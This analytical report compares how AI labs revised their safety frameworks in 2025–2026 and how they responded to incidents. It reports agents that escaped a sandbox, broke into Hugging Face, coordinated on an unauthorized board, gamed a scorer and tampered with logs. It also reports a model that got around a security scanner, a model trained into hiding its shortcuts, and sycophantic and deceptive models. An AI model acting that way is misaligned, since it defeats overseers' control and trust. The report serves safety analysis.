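OpenAI's rules for AI that speeds up research became looser in another way. Previously, OpenAI had to reduce a model's autonomy rating from high to medium before releasing it. Now, a model that reaches the new High threshold for self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI described this threshold as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need at the Critical threshold.

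OpenAI strengthened other parts of the framework. For every Critical threshold, it now promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. The beta had a single sentence on alignment, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this addition "much better".

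OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It still cited version 2 when it rated Astra Critical, two weeks after announcing the rewrite that Constantin reported.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's beta framework rated a model high for persuasion if its content could match the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI thought a critical model "would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The first of the framework's two worked examples was also about persuasion. In it, OpenAI withholds a newly trained model until safeguards lower its rating to medium.

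Version 2 has no persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks of persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

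This raised the risk OpenAI accepts. A model as persuasive as a national leader would no longer trigger a limit on release. Investigations may catch some misuse, but they begin after people have the model.

OpenAI published a reason for its change on persuasion, which it did not do for some other changes. But the reason depends on criteria introduced in the same document, and it doesn't address OpenAI's earlier warning. A model that could control a country's politics might well cause severe, irreversible harm. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, though it could have argued that such a model was implausible or that no test could detect one in advance.

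OpenAI took up the subject again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

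The legal document also sets a much lower bar for a disaster, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Recording those conditions could lead staff to question an assumption before it causes harm, if they take the requirement seriously. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that framework still omits persuasion.

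### OpenAI's competitor clause

Unlike the beta, Version 2 allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger.

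To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2024 competitor clause did not require the company to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's.

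Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to use a model for a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI might argue that stopping only 80 attempts would make little difference to the world's total risk. The clause would let it relax its safeguards that far, even if it would have found 80 unacceptable a month earlier. A third lab with the same clause could do the same, and the standard at all three would then depend on the least careful lab.

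Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival's release if the conditions above are met, but it still needs safeguards. Fortune described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause still changes a goal, because OpenAI now lets a rival's conduct justify a risk that it would otherwise have to reduce.

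Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment.

OpenAI protected one part of the framework from this effect. The framework measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so rivals' newer models can't raise that threshold. Rivals' models can affect only what OpenAI does once a model has crossed the threshold.

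The company disclosed the competitor clause in both its announcement and its changelog. In the changelog, it wrote that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk", but the beta had no such focus.

### Who checks OpenAI's work

In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its ratings and safeguards, and that it would keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing when it released them. Version 2 has no general promise of access. OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions these changes.

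This is a change of method, since OpenAI could accept the same amount of risk with or without auditors. But it makes the company's judgments harder to check, and those judgments matter more now that the release rule depends on whether OpenAI's own committee considers the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI has since allowed more scrutiny than version 2 requires. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessments may be more thorough than the audits OpenAI promised in 2023, but the April 2025 framework doesn't require the company to continue them.

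OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. It used to promise new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, including during training. It now ties most tests to deployment, including the deployment of powerful agents that only its own staff use, and tests a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. OpenAI explained that new reasoning techniques can improve models without as much extra training, which makes compute a poorer guide to when tests are due. The company has also added quick automated tests that it can run more often.

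A less visible edit changed how OpenAI revises the framework itself. Under the beta, a team that wanted a change had to submit the proposed text with a summary of the evidence for it "and evidence against". This came close to requiring the inquiry that double-loop learning involves. Staff may have prepared such a summary for version 2, but OpenAI published only its reasons in favour. Version 2 still has the Safety Advisory Group review proposed changes, but no longer requires anyone to present the evidence against them.

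### New values for OpenAI's models

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also added guidance on using context to understand what people want and removed much of its detailed advice on style.

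OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models are taking more consequential actions and will meet situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment, while staying under human oversight.

OpenAI's five new "core values" are values for its models, not safety goals for the company. OpenAI could train a model to be honest and careful while accepting either more or less risk that someone will steal it. None of the five values specifies when the company should hold a model back. The revision may not have changed the models' intended behaviour much either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers,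 so they teach a model little about hard cases.

The Model Spec affects catastrophic risk indirectly. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it cited the Spec's ban on using OpenAI products to manipulate political views as one of the remaining protections. OpenAI also lists training models to follow the Spec as a possible safeguard against misalignment. If OpenAI weakened those parts of the Spec, it could accept more risk without changing the Preparedness Framework.

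### Google DeepMind

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google may now have to hold back or restrict a model that its old framework would have allowed, so this is a goal-level change towards caution. Neither company had a mature way to measure the danger, but Google took this as a reason to start tracking it, which shows that OpenAI could have kept its category.

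The same revision covered misalignment more fully. Version 2.0 had already addressed models that might deceive the people overseeing them. Version 3.0 added the risk that a model could interfere with people's ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. It also extended Google's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google attributed the revision partly to lessons from applying earlier versions.

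Google's threshold for models that accelerate AI research became vaguer, however. The older wording gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress ("2x") as an example of substantial acceleration. Google removed the number, so it now has to decide what counts as substantial. If its models made AI progress 2.2 times as fast, a reader of the old framework could have argued that Google had crossed the threshold, but under the new wording Google could reply that it doesn't consider that increase substantial.

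Google may have had a good reason to drop the old figure, since it was only an example and progress is hard to measure precisely. We can't tell from the deletion whether Google will act earlier or later than before, so we can't classify it as a change in accepted risk, but it would make such a change much harder to detect. Anthropic kept a number when it shortened its own threshold for research acceleration, and then clarified what the number measured.

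Google DeepMind also considers marginal risk, the danger its model adds beyond what competitors' models already make possible. This rests on the same assumption as Larkfield's competitor clause and changes the goal in the same way.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic made a similar change, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's change attracted far more criticism, perhaps because its earlier promise had been firmer.

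Google's more recent revisions add tracking levels below the thresholds that call for its main safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google knows that a more dangerous model may follow and can prepare safeguards before it needs them. This improves Google's method but doesn't change how much danger it will tolerate from a model that reaches the higher threshold.

### Meta

Meta's 2025 framework had three risk levels. Meta could release a moderate-risk model. A high-risk model gave significant help towards a catastrophe, but not enough to bring one about, and Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. It would stop developing a critical-risk model.

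In the second version of Meta's framework, from April 2026, the instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This may be a small change, since Meta could already release a high-risk model after making it safer. Whether Meta has changed its goal depends on how far the mitigations must reduce the risk, which isn't clear from the new label alone. If they must still bring it down to moderate, only the default has changed. If a smaller reduction is enough, Meta will release models it would previously have kept back, and its goal has changed.

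The default still matters. Under "Do not release", staff who wanted to launch a model had to show that it had become safe enough. Under "Deploy with mitigations", more of the burden of proof may fall on staff who want to stop the launch. Mitigations that would work for a model on Meta's own servers may also do little if people can download the weights, because they can then remove many of the safeguards and Meta can't take the model back.

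Zhu's counts are more favourable to this revision, showing 57 new commitments and slightly more old ones tightened than loosened. Much of the framework may therefore have become more demanding. But 57 procedural additions would not make up for one change to the release rule if that change let through a model capable of helping cause a catastrophe. Whether the additions make up for the change depends on what the mitigations must achieve.

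Meta has taken competitors into account since its first framework, whose test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model can fall outside that test because it is harmless or because someone else's model already offers the same help. Rivals' releases could therefore already change whether a Meta model met a threshold, so Meta never had to add a clause that lowers its standards in response to them.

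### Microsoft

When deciding how dangerous a model was under its first framework, Microsoft also considered how much help the model gave beyond existing tools and information, including models whose weights anyone can download. Each new downloadable model reduces the help that Microsoft's next model adds.

Microsoft's second edition changed the review schedule from every six months to at least once a year. This is a change of method, because Microsoft could hold the same standard and check it less often, although mistakes in the framework might last longer before anyone corrected them. California's law and the European Code of Practice allow at most twelve months between routine reviews, so Microsoft may simply have matched the legal minimum.

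Microsoft's draft code for its own models, a separate document published in September, is more ambitious about goals. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Hall would recognize this as a hierarchy of goals, but like OpenAI's Model Spec, the code ranks goals for the company's models rather than for the company itself. A commitment to delay a profitable model whose obedience is uncertain would show how Microsoft ranks its own goals, and the code doesn't include one. For now, the code is evidence of what Microsoft says it wants, since the company had not yet used the draft in training when it was published and plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

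### xAI

xAI's unusually precise rule on honesty, the MASK limit of one in two, dates from August 2025. The benchmark puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. The company later replaced the limit with a qualitative standard.

The old limit was lenient, and a benchmark score is a narrow measure of whether people can trust a model. A company could drop it for good reasons, such as models having learned to recognize the test. A qualitative standard might even be stricter, if xAI's staff apply it rigorously. But outsiders can't check whether xAI meets the new standard as they could with the old one. If they had run MASK on a released model and found that it lied 55% of the time, they would have shown that xAI had missed its own target.

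xAI gave no reason for this change, just as it published no account of its other revisions. Readers have to compare the texts themselves or rely on groups such as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The most recent revision came in June 2026, six months after California's duty to justify material modifications took effect. Because the law doesn't define a material modification, the missing account doesn't by itself prove a breach.

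Without a number or a reason, we can't tell whether xAI now accepts more or less dishonesty from its models. We therefore leave the change unclassified, and xAI has not shown that any inquiry led to it.

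## What labs changed after safety incidents

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI often revised their frameworks without saying what error they were correcting. After an incident, at least one error is clear, and we can compare the cause the lab named with what it changed.

### A flattering update in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

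OpenAI explained how it came to release an overly flattering model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had started rewarding the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and user trials. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

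Afterwards, OpenAI said it would build such tests, which was a change to its methods. It also promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. That went further, because the company was now prepared to give up a popular change if its testers were uneasy about it. It also admitted that it had not appreciated how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice, and said it would treat this use as part of its safety work.

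This is close to double-loop learning, since OpenAI identified an old priority, gave the evidence against it and explained the new one. But the harm was far from catastrophic, and the company gave up little by reversing the update. It was still unclear how OpenAI would respond to a lesson that required it to give up more.

### What went wrong in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to see their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment, or sandbox, to contain them.

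Some of the agents escaped the sandbox, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's, apparently to find the answers to the test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never intended to release, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached limited internal data at Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

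Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his summary that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also worked for days on ways to trick the scorer and tried to tamper with logs.

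OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. According to the technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. A week later a shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

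The new escape began the next day. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity internally on 19 July and told Hugging Face a day later that OpenAI's models were probably responsible.

The earlier signs resemble the insulation that fell from the shuttle Atlantis, because something had plainly gone wrong but had not yet done outsiders much harm. OpenAI did more than NASA had done after that flight, since it repaired the service and reported the flaw to the supplier. But it did not ask why its agents kept looking for flaws. It also had a version of what Vaughan called structural secrecy. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although some of its staff had seen those messages six weeks earlier.

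### The causes OpenAI named

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the primary lesson was the need for security and safety to "keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". This lesson is uncontroversial and doesn't identify any decision that anyone should have made differently.

According to the technical report, which was much more specific, many of the test's tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time were also more likely to probe their surroundings and join the discussion.

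OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Some agents had succeeded by finding an answer they were supposed to work out, or by using parts of the system they were supposed to leave alone. These attempts were rewarded too, so the agents learned to do this more often. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that the behaviour had increased over the course of training.

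Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the research model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of where it had focused its monitoring. On 18 August, it wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning for frontier models. Eight days later, in the technical report, it wrote that it had concentrated on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

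In July, OpenAI had described a related problem elsewhere in the company. A model working for its own staff had got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of that model and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, but the tests that led to the breach didn't have this protection. Argyris and Schön would probably say that the lesson had stayed within one part of the company and hadn't become organizational learning.

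OpenAI also called the breach the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A rare accident calls for repairs, but if the tendency behind it is common, the company has to ask whether its training produces models it can safely run at all. The conditions in OpenAI's account (impossible tasks, long working times and a message board) may not often coincide, but OpenAI also wrote that models exploit flaws in their rewards at every frontier lab. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Those cases are too varied to give a rate of serious breaches, but they make it hard to treat the underlying behaviour as rare.

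Wijk and colleagues studied the agents, but no outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI's decisions. The explanation of why staff let the June run continue therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

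### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models, restricted access to their weights, and paused some training. It accepted slower research while it fixed the flaws. Over the next four months, it rebuilt much of the environment in which it trains and tests models. The table combines OpenAI's August accounts with a Japanese report on the measures OpenAI published in November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

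| Subject | Before the incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests | Missed some runs in which models used tools | Required for every such run with a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access in frontier training | Available to some runs through controlled services | None |
| Severe alerts | Responders judged whether to stop a run | Staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
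| Stopping a model | No central system for research runs | A central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Misaligned behaviour | No dedicated protocol in the incident plan | A protocol, still in development in August, that sets out what to escalate and who decides |

The rule on alerts addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly. Responders let the run continue that day because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a positive reason to let it continue.

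The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they detect something worrying, slower automated investigators examine the model's written reasoning and actions. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. These claims deserve some caution because OpenAI tested its defences on an attack it had already studied.

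A second incident gives better evidence. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI had taken eleven days to notice the July incident. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, although the August rule called for a pause after 30 minutes of uncertainty. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

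In a further repair, OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train frontier models without internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the decision to a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened environments and new routes to the internet, which OpenAI could then close before training resumed. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, the central stopping system, which removes one possible reason for a delay like September's.

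OpenAI's corrections are a good example of single-loop learning. The company fixed one error, then another, and the time it took to notice an escape fell from days to minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, it now investigates every safeguard failure, even if nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose making an incident public. If people disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### Astra and the unfinished framework

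OpenAI announced most of the August changes together with its plans for the Preparedness Framework. Newspapers and technology sites reported that it was rewriting the document, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI described a more modest change in its written statement, saying that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one.

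OpenAI made the changes because of both the breach and its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a wider tightening as models became more capable. Astra had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. We can't tell which changes OpenAI would have made for Astra without the breach.

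OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and says that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. The company also limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security work.

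Version 2 of the framework allowed OpenAI to release Astra if it judged its safeguards sufficient. The release came less than four weeks after the first finding that Astra might be Critical. So even at the framework's highest level of danger, OpenAI can release a model once it judges that it has strengthened its safeguards enough, and it can reach that judgment fairly quickly. This was not a change of goal, because OpenAI applied its existing rule to Astra.

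OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its *Safety* page listed nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, none of them a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the November measures in a separate document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company protects models in research, in internal use and after release.

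There is no new text to compare with version 2, so the rewrite can't yet be judged. Version 2 required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and focused on the risk of releasing a model. The Hugging Face incident, however, happened in the lab, with a model nobody planned to release. OpenAI now requires monitoring during the training and testing of models below Critical, and wants the framework to cover a model from training onwards.

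The most ambitious idea is in the September guidelines, where OpenAI wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

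If OpenAI makes the documentation compulsory, it may have to stop training runs that version 2 would let it continue. Whether that would be a change of goal depends on how strong the argument has to be, which the guidelines don't specify. A lab that discovers training is more dangerous than it thought needs better evidence just to keep its risk where it was. If OpenAI set a higher standard than that, it would be accepting less risk than before.

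### Anthropic's own breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reported in August. eWeek reports a similar disclosure from Meta. These cases suggest that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's software. Labs test hacking ability by giving a model a hard target, and the tests are most informative with some safeguards off. If the test environment is imperfectly isolated, a model that keeps pursuing its target may end up attacking someone else's systems.

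Anthropic said it had discovered evidence, which suggests that it had not understood what was happening when its models breached those systems. If so, its monitoring had a gap much like OpenAI's, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's incident may have helped to expose it. Learning from another organization's failure is less harmful than waiting for one's own, which is a reason to publish detailed incident reports.

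Anthropic has not revised its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.4, which took effect about two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic could have rebuilt its test environments without changing the policy, but the breaches have not changed how much risk it accepts under that policy. The policy also has no separate category for cyberattacks, so if a model broke into a real company, that alone would not cross one of the policy's thresholds.

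### Google's misapplied penalty

Google's incident exposed a weakness in the kind of monitoring that OpenAI has just expanded, though it harmed nobody outside the company. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

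Under Google's penalty, the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

The cause was a mistake in setting up the run, which Google could correct without changing its views. Google already had a rule against penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and it presented the results as an example of why the rule is needed. Single-loop learning was appropriate here because the assumption behind the rule was sound, and the accident gave Google better evidence for it. Publishing the figures was useful to other labs, which might otherwise penalize a model's reasoning on purpose.

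### Whether OpenAI revised an assumption

The best candidate for a deeper change came in November. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said it had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. It therefore monitors its frontier models in most settings and in all internal work that involves tools.

OpenAI ran its most capable models with safeguards switched off because it thought the sandbox would hold them, so the old belief was also part of its justification for running dangerous tests at all. OpenAI has now said what it used to rely on, what evidence undermined it and what it will do instead. This is more than it offered for most of its changes in April 2025, and it meets our conditions for showing an inquiry. Outside researchers have reached much the same view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they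 don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

However, the belief was about how well a safeguard works. Suppose Larkfield, our invented lab, contains its models in a sandbox that it expects to fail once in 10,000 tests. It then learns that the sandbox fails once in 100. So it adds a monitor that misses one escape in 100. If the two fail independently, an escape goes unnoticed in

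1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of tests, and Larkfield is back where it thought it was. It has abandoned a false belief and bought a second safeguard, but it accepts the same risk as before. A lab that had never questioned its goal would have done exactly this.

By that test, OpenAI's monitoring is a large change, but only in method. Hall would call it a new instrument for an old goal. OpenAI gave up compute and delayed research, which is decent evidence that it takes the goal seriously. But this doesn't show that the goal changed, because OpenAI was putting more resources into protection it thought it already had.

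The calculation works only if the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. This is the repair's weakest point, because a model skilled enough to get out of a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. In July, the agents described their deceptions very explicitly in their written reasoning, which made them easy to catch in retrospect. Google's accident produced a model that was less forthcoming. OpenAI's detectors also inspect a model's internal activity and actions, so they don't depend entirely on its candour, and the company backs them up with people and other safeguards. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often all the layers would fail together.

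日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also considers alignment too unreliable, at the current state of research, to prevent harm by itself during training. Together with OpenAI's conclusion about isolation, this raises a question about its goals, which is whether it should train more capable models before it can fully rely on either safeguard. OpenAI says it will combine several imperfect safeguards and continue, and will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. That may be right, but OpenAI has not published an inquiry that compares this approach with waiting, or an estimate of the remaining risk.

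OpenAI's policy statements have moved somewhat further. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the incident to argue for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. In another statement, OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would change a lab's goal, because the lab would have to forgo some capability even if it could sell it.

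In the same statement, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and offer the limits as a starting point for shared standards among labs. OpenAI has not yet added such a limit to the framework that governs its own models.

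## Decisions to pause or slow development

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons. A lab that stops work loses time and possibly revenue, so stopping is better evidence of what it cares about than a promise in a safety framework. The strength of that evidence depends on what stopped, what continued and what the lab lost.

### What stopped and what carried on

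OpenAI's August halts followed the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. Axios reported the halts on 18 August. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's decisions became public on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Lab | What stopped | What continued | How long | What would end it |
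|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Preparing Astra, which it released on 3 September | Two weeks | Apparently over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Other training | No end date reported | No condition reported |
| OpenAI | Many Astra and cyber-related research workloads | Other research | Open-ended | A tougher security standard |
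| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | Shelved | Replaced by the later model |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Access to existing models | Open-ended | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Not stated | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security |

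Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a model it has yet to build. Its separate release pause lasts until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. News reports often treated these two decisions as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. Neither decision affects the models already on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes of the pretraining delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

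We know little about who made these decisions. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, and Axios attributed OpenAI's halts to the company. Neither account shows whether a board or a safety committee had to approve the decisions, or whether anyone objected.

None of the reported conditions for ending a pause involves rivals. This is a little surprising for Anthropic, whose policy since version 3.0 has required a delay only in situations that depend on rivals, such as when it has a clear lead. Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably had no such lead and seems to have delayed when its policy didn't require it to. Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The six-week delay is at least weak evidence that one will slow down for other reasons.

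The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up a product. According to Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. The decision fits OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour, made after the flattering update of 2025, although this time the company had test results that gave it a reason to stop. OpenAI also had a newer model out in November, so the decision set it back only by weeks.

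Google DeepMind's head of AI safety signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is the nearest thing to a decision to pause or slow development at the lab, though signing the statement doesn't delay a model. Johnson lists Google among the companies whose models escaped test environments over the summer, so Google had a similar reason to consider stopping. Axios and Johnson describe no comparable pause at Google, but they were writing about other companies, so this doesn't establish that Google never held anything back.

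### What the delays cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after they began trading (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). We can't read much into one day's price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have moved the shares. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic defied its shareholders.

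It is also unclear whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The chance of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against presenting an ordinary gap in the schedule as a pause. Anthropic now has outside evaluators with employee-like access, including METR, who could settle the question if they were free to publish their findings.

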